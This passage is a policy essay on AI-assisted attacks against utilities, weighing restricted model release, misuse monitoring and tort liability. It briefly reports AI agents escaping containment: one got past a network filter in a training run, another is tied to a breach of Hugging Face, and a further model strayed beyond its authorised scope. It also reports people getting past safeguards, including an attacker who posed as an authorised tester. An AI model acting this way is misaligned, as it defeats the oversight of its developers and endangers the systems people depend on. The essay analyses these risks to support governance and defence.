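In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from broad release and gave it only to selected organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* explained that the company was still developing the safeguards it would need for a broad release. Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much more capable the withheld model was. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can reproduce software flaws, compared with 66.6 per cent for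 Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next best model.

Those are Anthropic's own figures, and the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. AISI's tests give him some support, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as the first Mythos checkpoint on a simulated office network. Holding back one model achieves little if a rival sells a comparable one. A single company can't fix that, which is a reason to prefer a rule for all developers.

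Access restrictions can also fail. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that members of an online community had gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems and were using it regularly, according to OKDIARIO's *Anthropic kept Mythos away from the public because it was too dangerous* (2026). They were apparently curious rather than malicious, and Anthropic said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

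More partners mean more ways in. Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, and in June Anthropic announced roughly 150 more in over 15 countries, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure* reported. Suppose that each partner independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39 with 50 partners, and 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87 with 200.

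The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the direction of the effect isn't in doubt. The developer can at least recover from a leak of this kind, because it still runs the model and can cut off the intruder's access.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical cyber level, the highest in its safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions.

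An attacker first had to get access to Mythos Preview, whereas anyone who pays can use Astra, which has dangerous abilities. Astra's refusals and filters therefore have to work every time, and for this kind of release, testing the safeguards is as important as testing the capability. AISI tested both for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Evaluators have found ways past some developers' safeguards.

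### Detecting misuse

Monitoring can interrupt an attack that has already begun. Software scans customers' requests for signs of hacking, staff investigate the suspicious ones, and the developer blocks the account. At a water utility, the best moment to block an intruder would be after they have entered the office network but before they have worked out how to reach the pumps.

The best evidence that developer safeguards work is still the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic found by monitoring how customers used Claude. The Mexican intruder, who used Claude for weeks by claiming to be an authorised tester, is the best evidence that they sometimes fail. Because Anthropic mostly publishes the cases it catches, nobody outside the company can work out what share of misuse it detects.

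Bans can also come too late. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that the fastest AI-assisted attacks went from first access to stolen data in 25 minutes, according to POWER's *Project Glasswing*. If an investigation takes a week, the ban can protect only later victims. The developer may have more time to stop sabotage than theft, because an attacker who wants to damage a pump has to learn how the plant works and may ask the model many revealing questions.

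Anthropic seems to think its misuse detection isn't yet good enough for its most capable models. In November 2026 it postponed general release of some of them until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improved, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The delay is more informative than a statement of confidence would be, because it presumably cost the company sales.

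### Stolen models and escaped agents

Anyone who steals a closed model's weights (its trained parameters) can use it as an open-weight model. Anthropic has built restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, and it has publicly reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret because it reflects both the company's effort and how many issues it had left open despite having excellent tools, and many of the issues may have been trivial.

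Protecting a model's weights mainly guards against theft by governments and rich criminal groups, since few others could steal them. It doesn't prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers, because distillation requires only ordinary access.

Nothing can replace a developer's safeguards when the risk comes from its own agents, but most of the evidence from 2026 is about those safeguards failing. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its rules, and in August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Even so, on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

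OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a much wider pause on training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It disclosed the incident within about five days, whereas its full report on Hugging Face took six weeks. The containment still had gaps, but OpenAI responded faster, which matters a lot to a utility that an escaped agent might reach next.

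Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a more capable new model to improve later ones. The wait gives its staff time to look for bad behaviour. But such a wait wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

### Early access for defenders

A restricted release can also let defenders find flaws before attackers do. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run on, for 27 years. If a utility uses such a firewall between its office and plant networks, an update could close a route into the plant that nobody had known about.

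Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software by 22 May. Centrii, citing Anthropic, says partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, though that count may include minor ones. Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than on finding them.

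The early figures on patching were poor. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the company's public count for open-source software. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of those flaws (6 per cent). Anthropic's own project was only about six weeks old, and some maintainers had probably just received their reports, so the low share is less damning than it looks. But Schneier found the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Garrity (2026), in *Anthropic Glasswing Receipts*, found that the company hadn't updated its public ledger of flaws between late May and around the beginning of September, so outsiders couldn't use it during that time to check whether patching had caught up.

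Utilities had to wait for access. Anthropic's first partners were mostly technology and finance firms, and Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that the makers of industrial systems were pressing to join. Dragos joined in June and, according to Lavender's *Dragos Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure*, planned to share what it learned about using AI to secure operational technology. Duke Energy, one of the largest US power companies, got the model in late summer, after utilities had spent months asking Anthropic and the government for access.

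On 8 October Anthropic announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program with 11 founding partners, including Dragos, Hitachi and the equipment maker Rockwell Automation. Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that the partners would get models, on-site engineers and threat research to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. Working through these companies makes sense because a town with one IT contractor can't use a frontier model to test its own controllers, but it doesn't help towns that can't afford the companies' services. Anthropic hadn't explained who would pay for the computing or how partners would test fixes without interrupting service.

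A separate programme offers state and local governments $15 million in credits for Anthropic's models. Smaller bodies can apply for up to $100,000, and those that run power, water or transit may get more, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*. At $100,000 each, the credits would cover 150 recipients.

Many of these schemes find flaws faster than anyone can repair them, especially in plants that can't easily stop for an update. Anthropic also launched a free scanner for open-source code that sends its findings to maintainers without human review. Some of those findings will be wrong and will waste the time of maintainers who are already behind. In *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, Constantin (2026) quotes the company conceding that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that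 AI cannot fix".

### How much time the open-weight lag buys

Attackers who can't use a closed model can wait for a similarly capable open-weight one. In its July 2026 comparison, AISI put the lag between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months and described it as time for defenders to prepare.

The lag could be longer for the most dangerous abilities. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggests that open-weight models hadn't done so by summer. Kimi K3 beat other open-weight models on offensive tasks but was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It didn't refuse to help with attacks, so its safeguards provided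 no protection in the test.

In four to seven months, a utility can do most of what would have protected it in July 2026. It can replace factory passwords, disconnect exposed controllers, remove forgotten remote links, test its backups and rehearse running the plant by hand. Much of this work takes days per site, and the obstacle is a shortage of people to do it. A power company that checks for updates every 35 days, as NERC requires, would complete three checks in four months and six in seven months.

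Repairing the plant itself is slower. Suppose that a plant can install updates only during one maintenance shutdown a year, and that the manufacturer needs two months to write and test a fix. A four-month lag leaves two months for the shutdown to fall in, and a seven-month lag leaves five. The chance that the plant gets the fix in time is

2/12 ≈ 17 per cent, or 5/12 ≈ 42 per cent.

Replacing old controllers or redesigning a network takes years. *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that Project Armor, the US Energy Department's effort to harden energy sites, will run for five years. Open-weight models could catch up with the frontier eight to fifteen times in that period. Hitachi (2026) sensibly concludes that operators should redesign their systems on the assumption that attacks will happen.

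Defenders also lose some of the lead time when they get access late. If open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview on the usual schedule, four to seven months after Anthropic announced it, they would have done so between early August and early November. Duke Energy received the model in late summer, so it would have had between no time and perhaps two months before they caught up. Government help was also limited. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration had cut the funding and staff of CISA, which would be the natural coordinator. S&P Global reported that the president ordered agencies in June to help small operators, including local utilities, get AI security tools.

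Delaying hackers' access to new AI capabilities reduces damage even if operators don't use the time to improve their defenses. Halstead and Righetti's model implies that giving many moderately skilled hackers elite exploits would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage. If so, keeping those exploits from all of them for four months would save at least $0.3 billion, and for seven months as much as $5.8 billion. Leaks and partial restrictions would reduce the saving, and much of the damage would fall outside infrastructure. But these amounts are large compared with the cost of testing a model and limiting who can use it.

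### Attackers who can do without the best models

Most recorded attacks on infrastructure required far less capability than frontier models offer, so the case against developer duties does not depend on open-weight models catching up with the frontier. If future attacks resemble those on Minnesota's water utilities, which relied on exposed devices and often on factory passwords, money spent on developers' safeguards would do more good if it were spent at the utilities.

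How much safeguards reduce AI-assisted attacks depends on what attackers do after the developer stops them:

share stopped = share using monitored models × chance of detection in time × share who then give up.

Suppose that 60 per cent of AI-assisted attackers use a monitored model, the developer catches half of them in time, and 40 per cent of those caught give up instead of switching to another model. The safeguards then stop 12 per cent of the attacks, which is less than the 20 per cent that a duty costing $300 million a year had to stop in the earlier break-even example. If an open-weight model is nearly as good and only 10 per cent of those caught give up, the safeguards stop 3 per cent. These inputs are guesses, and the share who give up is probably the least certain, since nobody has published a study of what banned hackers do next.

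Attackers who switch to open-weight models after a ban are likely to be the competent ones, because running a large model and building tools around it takes money and some skill. A ban is therefore more of an obstacle to a teenager than to a state agency. North Korea's Kimsuky group already runs its models locally. This is a reason to expect developers' safeguards to reduce the many small attacks more than the rare severe ones, which most of the bills are about.

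The objection doesn't apply to escaped agents, and it is weaker for attacks that only the newest models can carry out. Sabin quoted Steve Swick, a former head of security at American Electric Power, who described the spread of attack-planning ability as "a clock that is moving faster than we've ever seen". Restricted release can delay that spread by a few months at a time, which helps only if someone is repairing vulnerable systems in the meantime.

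### What refusals cost defenders

As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, a model often can't distinguish a saboteur's request from an engineer's, and the attackers in Mexico and Taiwan exploited this. A developer can make its model refuse more requests, but most of the people it turns away will be honest.

For example, 10 out of 10,000 security requests might come from attackers. A filter that blocks 90 per cent of the attackers' requests and 2 per cent of the others would stop nine malicious requests and about 200 legitimate ones. That might be worthwhile if each refusal delays an engineer by ten minutes and each attack could shut down a town's water, but it isn't if the engineer gives up and leaves a serious flaw unfixed, or if the attacker gets past the filter by rewording the request.

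Verifying customers is better than making a model guess their intentions. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access for security teams that meet its requirements. A verified team can do work that the model would refuse to do for a stranger, and the developer knows whom to investigate if something goes wrong. But applying can be slow. Duke Energy has a chief security officer who can spend months asking for access and a rural water district doesn't, so verification favours the utilities that already have the best defences.

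Another reason for utilities to hesitate is that, according to Infobae, power companies are still working out how to use the models without exposing sensitive information about their networks. A utility can avoid that problem by running an open-weight model privately, so that no data goes back to the developer. Open-weight models weaken developers' control over attackers, but they are also useful to some defenders, and a law that drove their developers out of the market would harm those defenders.

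### Promises compared with legal requirements

Developers already take all of these measures to some degree without a law that requires them in detail.

| Measure | What developers did voluntarily | What a legal requirement could add |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Tested models and let AISI examine some of them | Tests at every frontier developer, including of later checkpoints |
| Restricted access | Anthropic limited Mythos Preview; OpenAI limited Astra's cyber functions | The same limits on rivals' comparable models |
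| Misuse detection | Monitored use, banned accounts, warned some victims | A duty to warn targets |
| Weight security | Anthropic restricted its most sensitive computing environments | Outside inspection |
| Limits on agents | Isolated tests; paused work after escapes | Fast reporting of escapes |
| Defender access | Anthropic's programmes for security firms, utilities and governments | A deadline for reaching critical operators |

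Some voluntary commitments have held. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. He promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. By November Anthropic had started working with some, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

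Other commitments haven't lasted. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new condition is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may lose the market to a less careful one. But it makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

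Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks anyway, and moved dozens of staff to security, alignment and monitoring. Amodei described the delay as a proactive decision, not a response to an incident. On this occasion the company was more cautious than its written policy requires, but nothing obliges it to be so again. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi similarly writes that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and he considers even its best practices inadequate.

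Amodei thinks voluntary commitments are insufficient and wants enforceable standards for the whole industry, including a regulator with the power to stop the training or release of a model that fails safety requirements. He has a commercial interest in such rules, since those that match what his company, Anthropic, already does would burden its rivals more. However, the regulator could also use that power against Anthropic.

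A law would be most useful where a developer's ability to keep a promise depends on what its competitors do. If every frontier developer had to restrict models above a certain level of hacking ability, none would lose customers to a rival by being careful. A law could also stop companies from lowering their own standards. California law requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and can rewrite it. A requirement to publish patching figures every month would have prevented the gap in Anthropic's ledger with little extra work.

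But legislators could easily write the wrong details into law. A statute that copied Anthropic's three levels of verified access or its 14-day wait would preserve arrangements that the company is still experimenting with, and might prevent better ones. A duty to give critical operators access by a deadline would have got Mythos Preview to Duke Energy sooner, while leaving the developer free to decide how to provide it. It would also have increased the number of people who could leak access, so the deadline would need to allow time to check who they are.

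## Liability as an alternative or addition to regulation

Legislators who fear writing the wrong precautions into a statute can leave the details to the courts. Tort law lets people sue those who harm them, and a judge or jury decides afterwards whether the defendant has to pay. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as America's default way of governing frontier AI, because some form of it almost certainly applies to developers already. However, tort liability is weaker for blackouts and water outages than that description suggests.

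### A bakery sues a developer

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to cut off power to a million households for two days. A bakery has to throw away $1,000 worth of dough and butter and loses $20,000 in sales. The owner learns that the developer knew of an easy way to get round the model's refusals and hadn't blocked it, so she sues the developer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

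A plaintiff has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care. People generally have a duty not to create unreasonable risks of physical harm, which can include the risk of making someone else's crime easier. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation that kept anthrax had a duty to guard against a thief using it to kill. But courts are cautious about imposing liability for blackouts. A tenant who fell on dark basement stairs during New York City's 1977 blackout sued the electricity company, which had been grossly negligent. The state's highest court rejected his claim in 1985, because his landlord was the company's customer for that part of the building and the judges wanted to limit how many people could sue.

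The owner also has to prove that the developer was careless. One well-known test, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes is disputed, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose that fixing the weakness would have cost $5 million and lowered the chance of this blackout by one percentage point. If the blackout costs $576 million, as in the earlier example, the expected saving is

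0.01 × $576 million = $5.76 million,

so the developer should have fixed it. But if the court counted only physical damage, and that came to a tenth of the total, the saving would be $576,000 and the developer would have acted reasonably.

A developer can't escape liability by showing that its rivals were just as lax. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner in breach of duty because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly lacked one. They argue that voluntary standards for managing AI risk can therefore serve as legal evidence of what is reasonable. It may be hard to find impartial experts to explain those standards to a jury. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the big developers founded and largely staff many of the independent testing groups, and some probably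 still own shares in those companies.

Causation is a bigger obstacle. The owner must show that the attacker used this developer's model, which is feasible if the developer kept logs but very difficult if the attacker ran an open-weight model privately. She must also show, normally as more likely than not, that the blackout would not have happened if the developer had fixed the weakness. If, as in the earlier illustration, 40 per cent of attackers whom a developer catches give up and the rest switch to another model, the blackout would probably have happened anyway, and she would lose.

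Ramakrishnan expects courts to be more lenient toward plaintiffs than this when a developer was clearly careless. In a 1998 case about a drug overdose, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. A judge who took this approach might let the bakery's case go to a jury.

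The developer will also argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would accept this defence only if the attacker used sophisticated methods to defeat the safeguards, since otherwise a developer could install weak ones and blame whoever got past them. The bakery also has a good answer under existing law, because a crime generally doesn't excuse a defendant if the danger of that crime is what made its conduct careless. Here, the danger that someone will attack a grid is the reason a developer should make its model refuse to help.

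### Why most victims would recover nothing

Even if the owner wins on all these points, she probably can't recover most of her losses. Courts rarely allow negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. One careless act can cost a huge number of people money, and judges worry that the liability would have no limit.

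In the classic example, contractors in England cut the power to a steelworks by digging through its supply cable. In 1972 the Court of Appeal awarded the factory the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that batch, but nothing for the four further batches it could have made before the power returned. In most US states, the bakery's owner could probably likewise claim for her dough and perhaps the profit on that bread, but not for her other lost sales. New Jersey courts have been more generous to identifiable groups whose losses were foreseeable.

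If a tenth of the $576 million is property damage, victims have claims worth $57.6 million, or about $58 per household. Nobody would sue alone for that amount, so a lawyer would have to combine the claims in a class action. If the class action had a one-in-four chance of success, the developer would expect to pay $14.4 million, or 2.5 per cent of the harm, which gives it little reason to take precautions.

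The rule could also affect a company in Hugging Face's position. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging anything, so the victim's only loss is the cost of investigating and protecting itself. He thinks current tort law offers no redress for that loss.

He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. Victims could then claim for some economic losses. The duty would help most clearly if an agent shut down a water plant unprompted. It is less certain to help the bakery, because a person directed that attack. No court has yet adopted the duty.

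### The case for keeping negligence

Despite these gaps, Ramakrishnan wants negligence to remain the main basis for suing developers, partly because it covers more situations than product liability. Product liability, the law on defective goods, applies only when a company sells or distributes something. Negligence rests on a general duty to take reasonable care, so it also covers an agent that escapes from an internal test or a model that a thief takes from a badly protected server.

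He also argues that negligence accounts better for a model's benefits. A developer earns only part of the value its model creates, so a rule that made it pay for all the harm would lead it to withhold useful abilities. For example, many people might ask for code that a few of them could use in an attack. A developer that pays for every misuse has a strong reason to refuse them all, including a utility's own engineers. The economist Steven Shavell has proposed subsidies for such benefits, but a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's reasons for refusing a particular request.

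This argument is persuasive for security tools that defenders need, but it is weak for escaped agents, because the escape itself benefits nobody and a developer can contain its models better while still testing them.

To make negligence easier to prove, Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction should be enough by itself for a jury to find a developer careless. Courts already allow similar inferences from accidents that don't normally happen without carelessness. Someone harmed by an escaped AI agent could then get to trial without finding out how the developer had set up its test. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

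### Strict liability and the comparison with blasting

Strict liability makes defendants pay for the harm they cause, no matter how careful they were. Courts apply it to a few activities, including blasting with dynamite. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers it viable when AI is so complex that nobody can tell who was at fault for an injury, but acknowledges that tort law has mostly taken a different approach.

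In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, proposed strict liability for catastrophes. It would declare the training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect full damages from any one of them. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after the release.

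Under the bill, the bakery's owner would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to show that the model caused the blackout. The bill doesn't settle whether she could recover lost sales. It treats a significant disruption of critical infrastructure as catastrophic whatever the cost, so her lawyer could argue that anyone the disruption hurt can sue. A judge used to the rule that generally bars recovery for purely economic loss might want clearer wording. The bill also doesn't define "significant", so the parties could spend years arguing over whether a day without water in one town qualifies.

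The bill works worst when a utility's own AI fails. If a utility's controller ran on a general-purpose frontier model and a serious outage followed, the developer would be strictly liable even if the utility had ignored the developer's warnings. The utility would be exempt under the bill, though victims could still sue it under other laws. The bill lets a developer that has paid damages seek a share from other developers, but does not provide for seeking one from a careless utility.

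Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that courts could hold AI developers strictly liable without a new statute. A blasting crew can't eliminate the risk that debris will land somewhere unexpected, and he thinks developers similarly can't eliminate the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure. Under strict liability, juries also wouldn't have to decide what counts as careful AI research. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for physical harm, so it would be harder to apply to stolen data than to a burst water main.

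The comparison with blasting works better when the developer controls the danger. A blaster chooses when and where to set off the charge. A developer has similar control over an agent in its own test, but an attacker who uses a released model chooses the victim and the method. In the attacker's case, the developer is more like a seller of dynamite, and courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods strictly liable for what buyers do with them.

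Another difficulty is that an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous under the American Law Institute's current summary of tort law, which many courts follow. Few companies train frontier models, but millions of people use them, so the result depends on whether a court defines the activity as training or use. Ramakrishnan expects more developers to build models with dangerous abilities, which would weaken the claim that training them is uncommon.

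The activity must also remain highly dangerous when everyone involved takes reasonable care. In an attack on a water plant, those involved include the utility, which can remove much of the risk by changing a factory password. Nobody knows how much risk of agents escaping would remain with good containment. Porcaro writes that OpenAI tested its model with few safeguards before the Hugging Face breach. If so, reasonable care might have prevented the breach, which would make it a good case for a negligence claim.

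Blasting is therefore a fair comparison for a developer's own experiments, but not for most misuse of released models. A legislature could still impose strict liability for both, but it would have to justify this by its effects, because existing doctrine doesn't support extending strict liability that far.

The best economic argument for strict liability is that it affects how much of a dangerous activity people do as well as how carefully they do it. In negligence cases, courts rarely ask whether a driver needed to make a trip, only whether he drove well. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts applying negligence would likewise overlook the decision to build a model whose dangers nobody knows how to prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the decision to release a model as careless in itself, as a Pennsylvania court did in 2014 for drugs too harmful for anyone to use.

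### When the developer cannot pay

Neither rule works well when the damage exceeds what the developer owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A firm that can pay at most $50 billion would pay the same for a $500 billion catastrophe as for a $50 billion one.

| Possible loss | Yearly chance | Expected harm | Firm's maximum bill | Firm's expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 1% | $500 million | $50 billion | $500 million |
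| $500 billion | 1% | $5 billion | $50 billion | $500 million |

After the larger loss, victims would receive at most ten cents for each dollar lost. The firm would also have too little reason to prevent that loss. Suppose a precaution costing $300 million would halve the chance of the $500 billion loss. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $2.5 billion a year but save a strictly liable firm only $250 million, so a firm that considered only its own costs wouldn't take it.

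A negligence rule can work better here. If the courts regard the precaution as reasonable, a firm that takes it owes nothing after a catastrophe. Spending $300 million on the precaution then eliminates $500 million in expected liability, so the firm takes it. This depends on courts judging care accurately, and it stops working if the precaution costs more than $500 million. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer already facing ruin may take on even riskier work because it has little left to lose.

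How much insolvency weakens liability for infrastructure harm depends on the size of the loss and of the firm. A firm that could pay $50 billion could cover a $10 billion grid attack, but a start-up with $100 million couldn't cover the blackout in the bakery example if every victim had a claim. For the largest developers, the rule on economic loss probably weakens liability more than insolvency does, except in the most extreme scenarios.

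### Sharing the bill among developers and insurers

Friedman proposes that other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. Each would contribute according to the risk it poses, which a regulator could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Surviving insurers already do something similar through state guaranty associations, which cover many of the claims against a failed one. If six developers could each pay $50 billion, victims of a $500 billion loss could recover up to $300 billion instead of $50 billion.

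Developers would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. They could also form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest US law firms have, and charge careless members more. One objection is that a developer might take more risks if its rivals paid for some of the damage. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay nothing until the responsible firm had exhausted its own funds. He also considers having them pay sooner if letting the firm fail would disrupt important safety work.

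A harder problem is that developers can't easily see what their rivals are doing. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, and a competitor would have had even less chance of preventing it. A catastrophe could also bankrupt careful firms along with the one at fault. Foreign developers of open-weight models might never pay. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely hold anyone liable.

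Compulsory insurance would raise money before a disaster. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a system modeled on the one for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for defined AI catastrophes, up to a cap well above what they could be expected to pay, and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable, which would reduce litigation and keep premiums down. But if that protection extended to utilities, it would remove one of their reasons to secure their plants. A cap also leaves some losses unpaid because, as Kierans and colleagues note about the US limit on nuclear liability, it doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

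Insurers might struggle to set a premium because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to base it on. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most kinds of AI loss seen so far, but those losses have been much smaller than a catastrophe. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude major state-backed attacks, and states are the attackers most capable of bringing down a grid. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm doesn't require insurance.

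### When rules before harm work better

Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in two papers in 1984. Liability works better when those who cause harm know more about the risks than a regulator does, and less well when they can't pay for the harm or may escape a lawsuit. Liability also tends to cost less to administer, because courts act only after harm occurs, while regulators have to supervise everyone.

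| Condition that favours rules before harm | Developers | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| They can't pay | True for extreme losses and small firms | Often true of small utilities |
| They may escape suit | Often true: untraceable models, economic loss | Often true: legal immunities, economic loss |
| They know less than a regulator | Mostly false about models; often true about plants | Mostly false about their plant; often true about attackers |

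The conditions that favour regulation over liability apply to operators at least as clearly as to developers. A town of 1,700 people couldn't compensate its neighbours for a serious water failure. Many US water utilities are public bodies with some legal immunity, and regulators often let electricity companies limit what they owe for outages. Small operators know their pumps, but they don't always know which of their controllers are connected to the internet. A simple rule against exposing controllers to the internet would therefore protect the public better than the threat of a lawsuit.

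Developers know far more about their models than any regulator, which seems to favour liability, but liability can make them reluctant to learn more. A worrying test result may later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of a danger, and can expose it to punitive damages. A developer that releases a model's weights also has no logs of how others use it, which could have connected the model to an attack. A legal duty to test models and disclose the results would counteract these incentives. It would also cost relatively little to enforce, since a regulator would inspect a handful of companies rather than about 50,000 water systems.

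In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging and that regulation before harm is "urgently required", backed by liability. To combine the two, he suggests that a legislature could impose extra damages on a developer that causes harm after failing to hire independent evaluators, or after omitting a precaution that a comparable rival used.

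### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When an AI agent escapes, that is nearly always the developer. When an attacker gets in through a factory-set password, it is usually the utility. When a utility's own AI fails, it is the utility if the AI had too much authority over equipment, or the supplier if the supplier concealed a known fault.

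The developer and the utility may both have cheap precautions against a sophisticated attack that uses a frontier model, and the law should encourage both to take them. Dividing liability in fixed shares weakens that incentive. Suppose a utility could spend $60,000 a year to remove a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 million loss. The precaution saves $100,000 a year in expected harm, so it is worth buying. If the utility knows it will pay only half of any loss, it saves just $50,000 and does not buy the precaution. If a careless utility must pay for the whole loss when the developer has been careful, it saves the full $100,000 by buying the precaution, so it does. The same reasoning applies to the developer.

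This is a reason to divide liability according to fault. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion to the bill on catastrophic harm, comes closer to doing so. It would treat frontier models as products and make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable if a defect in the model and their own conduct caused the harm. A court would then divide the cost among them according to what each contributed to the defect and the harm, and what each knew about the risks. A utility that used the model would count as a deployer, so it could no longer leave the developer to pay the whole cost.

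The companion bill would also make developers keep test results and logs of model behaviour for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce these records, the court could assume that they would have helped the victim's case. That would make it much easier to work out who was at fault.
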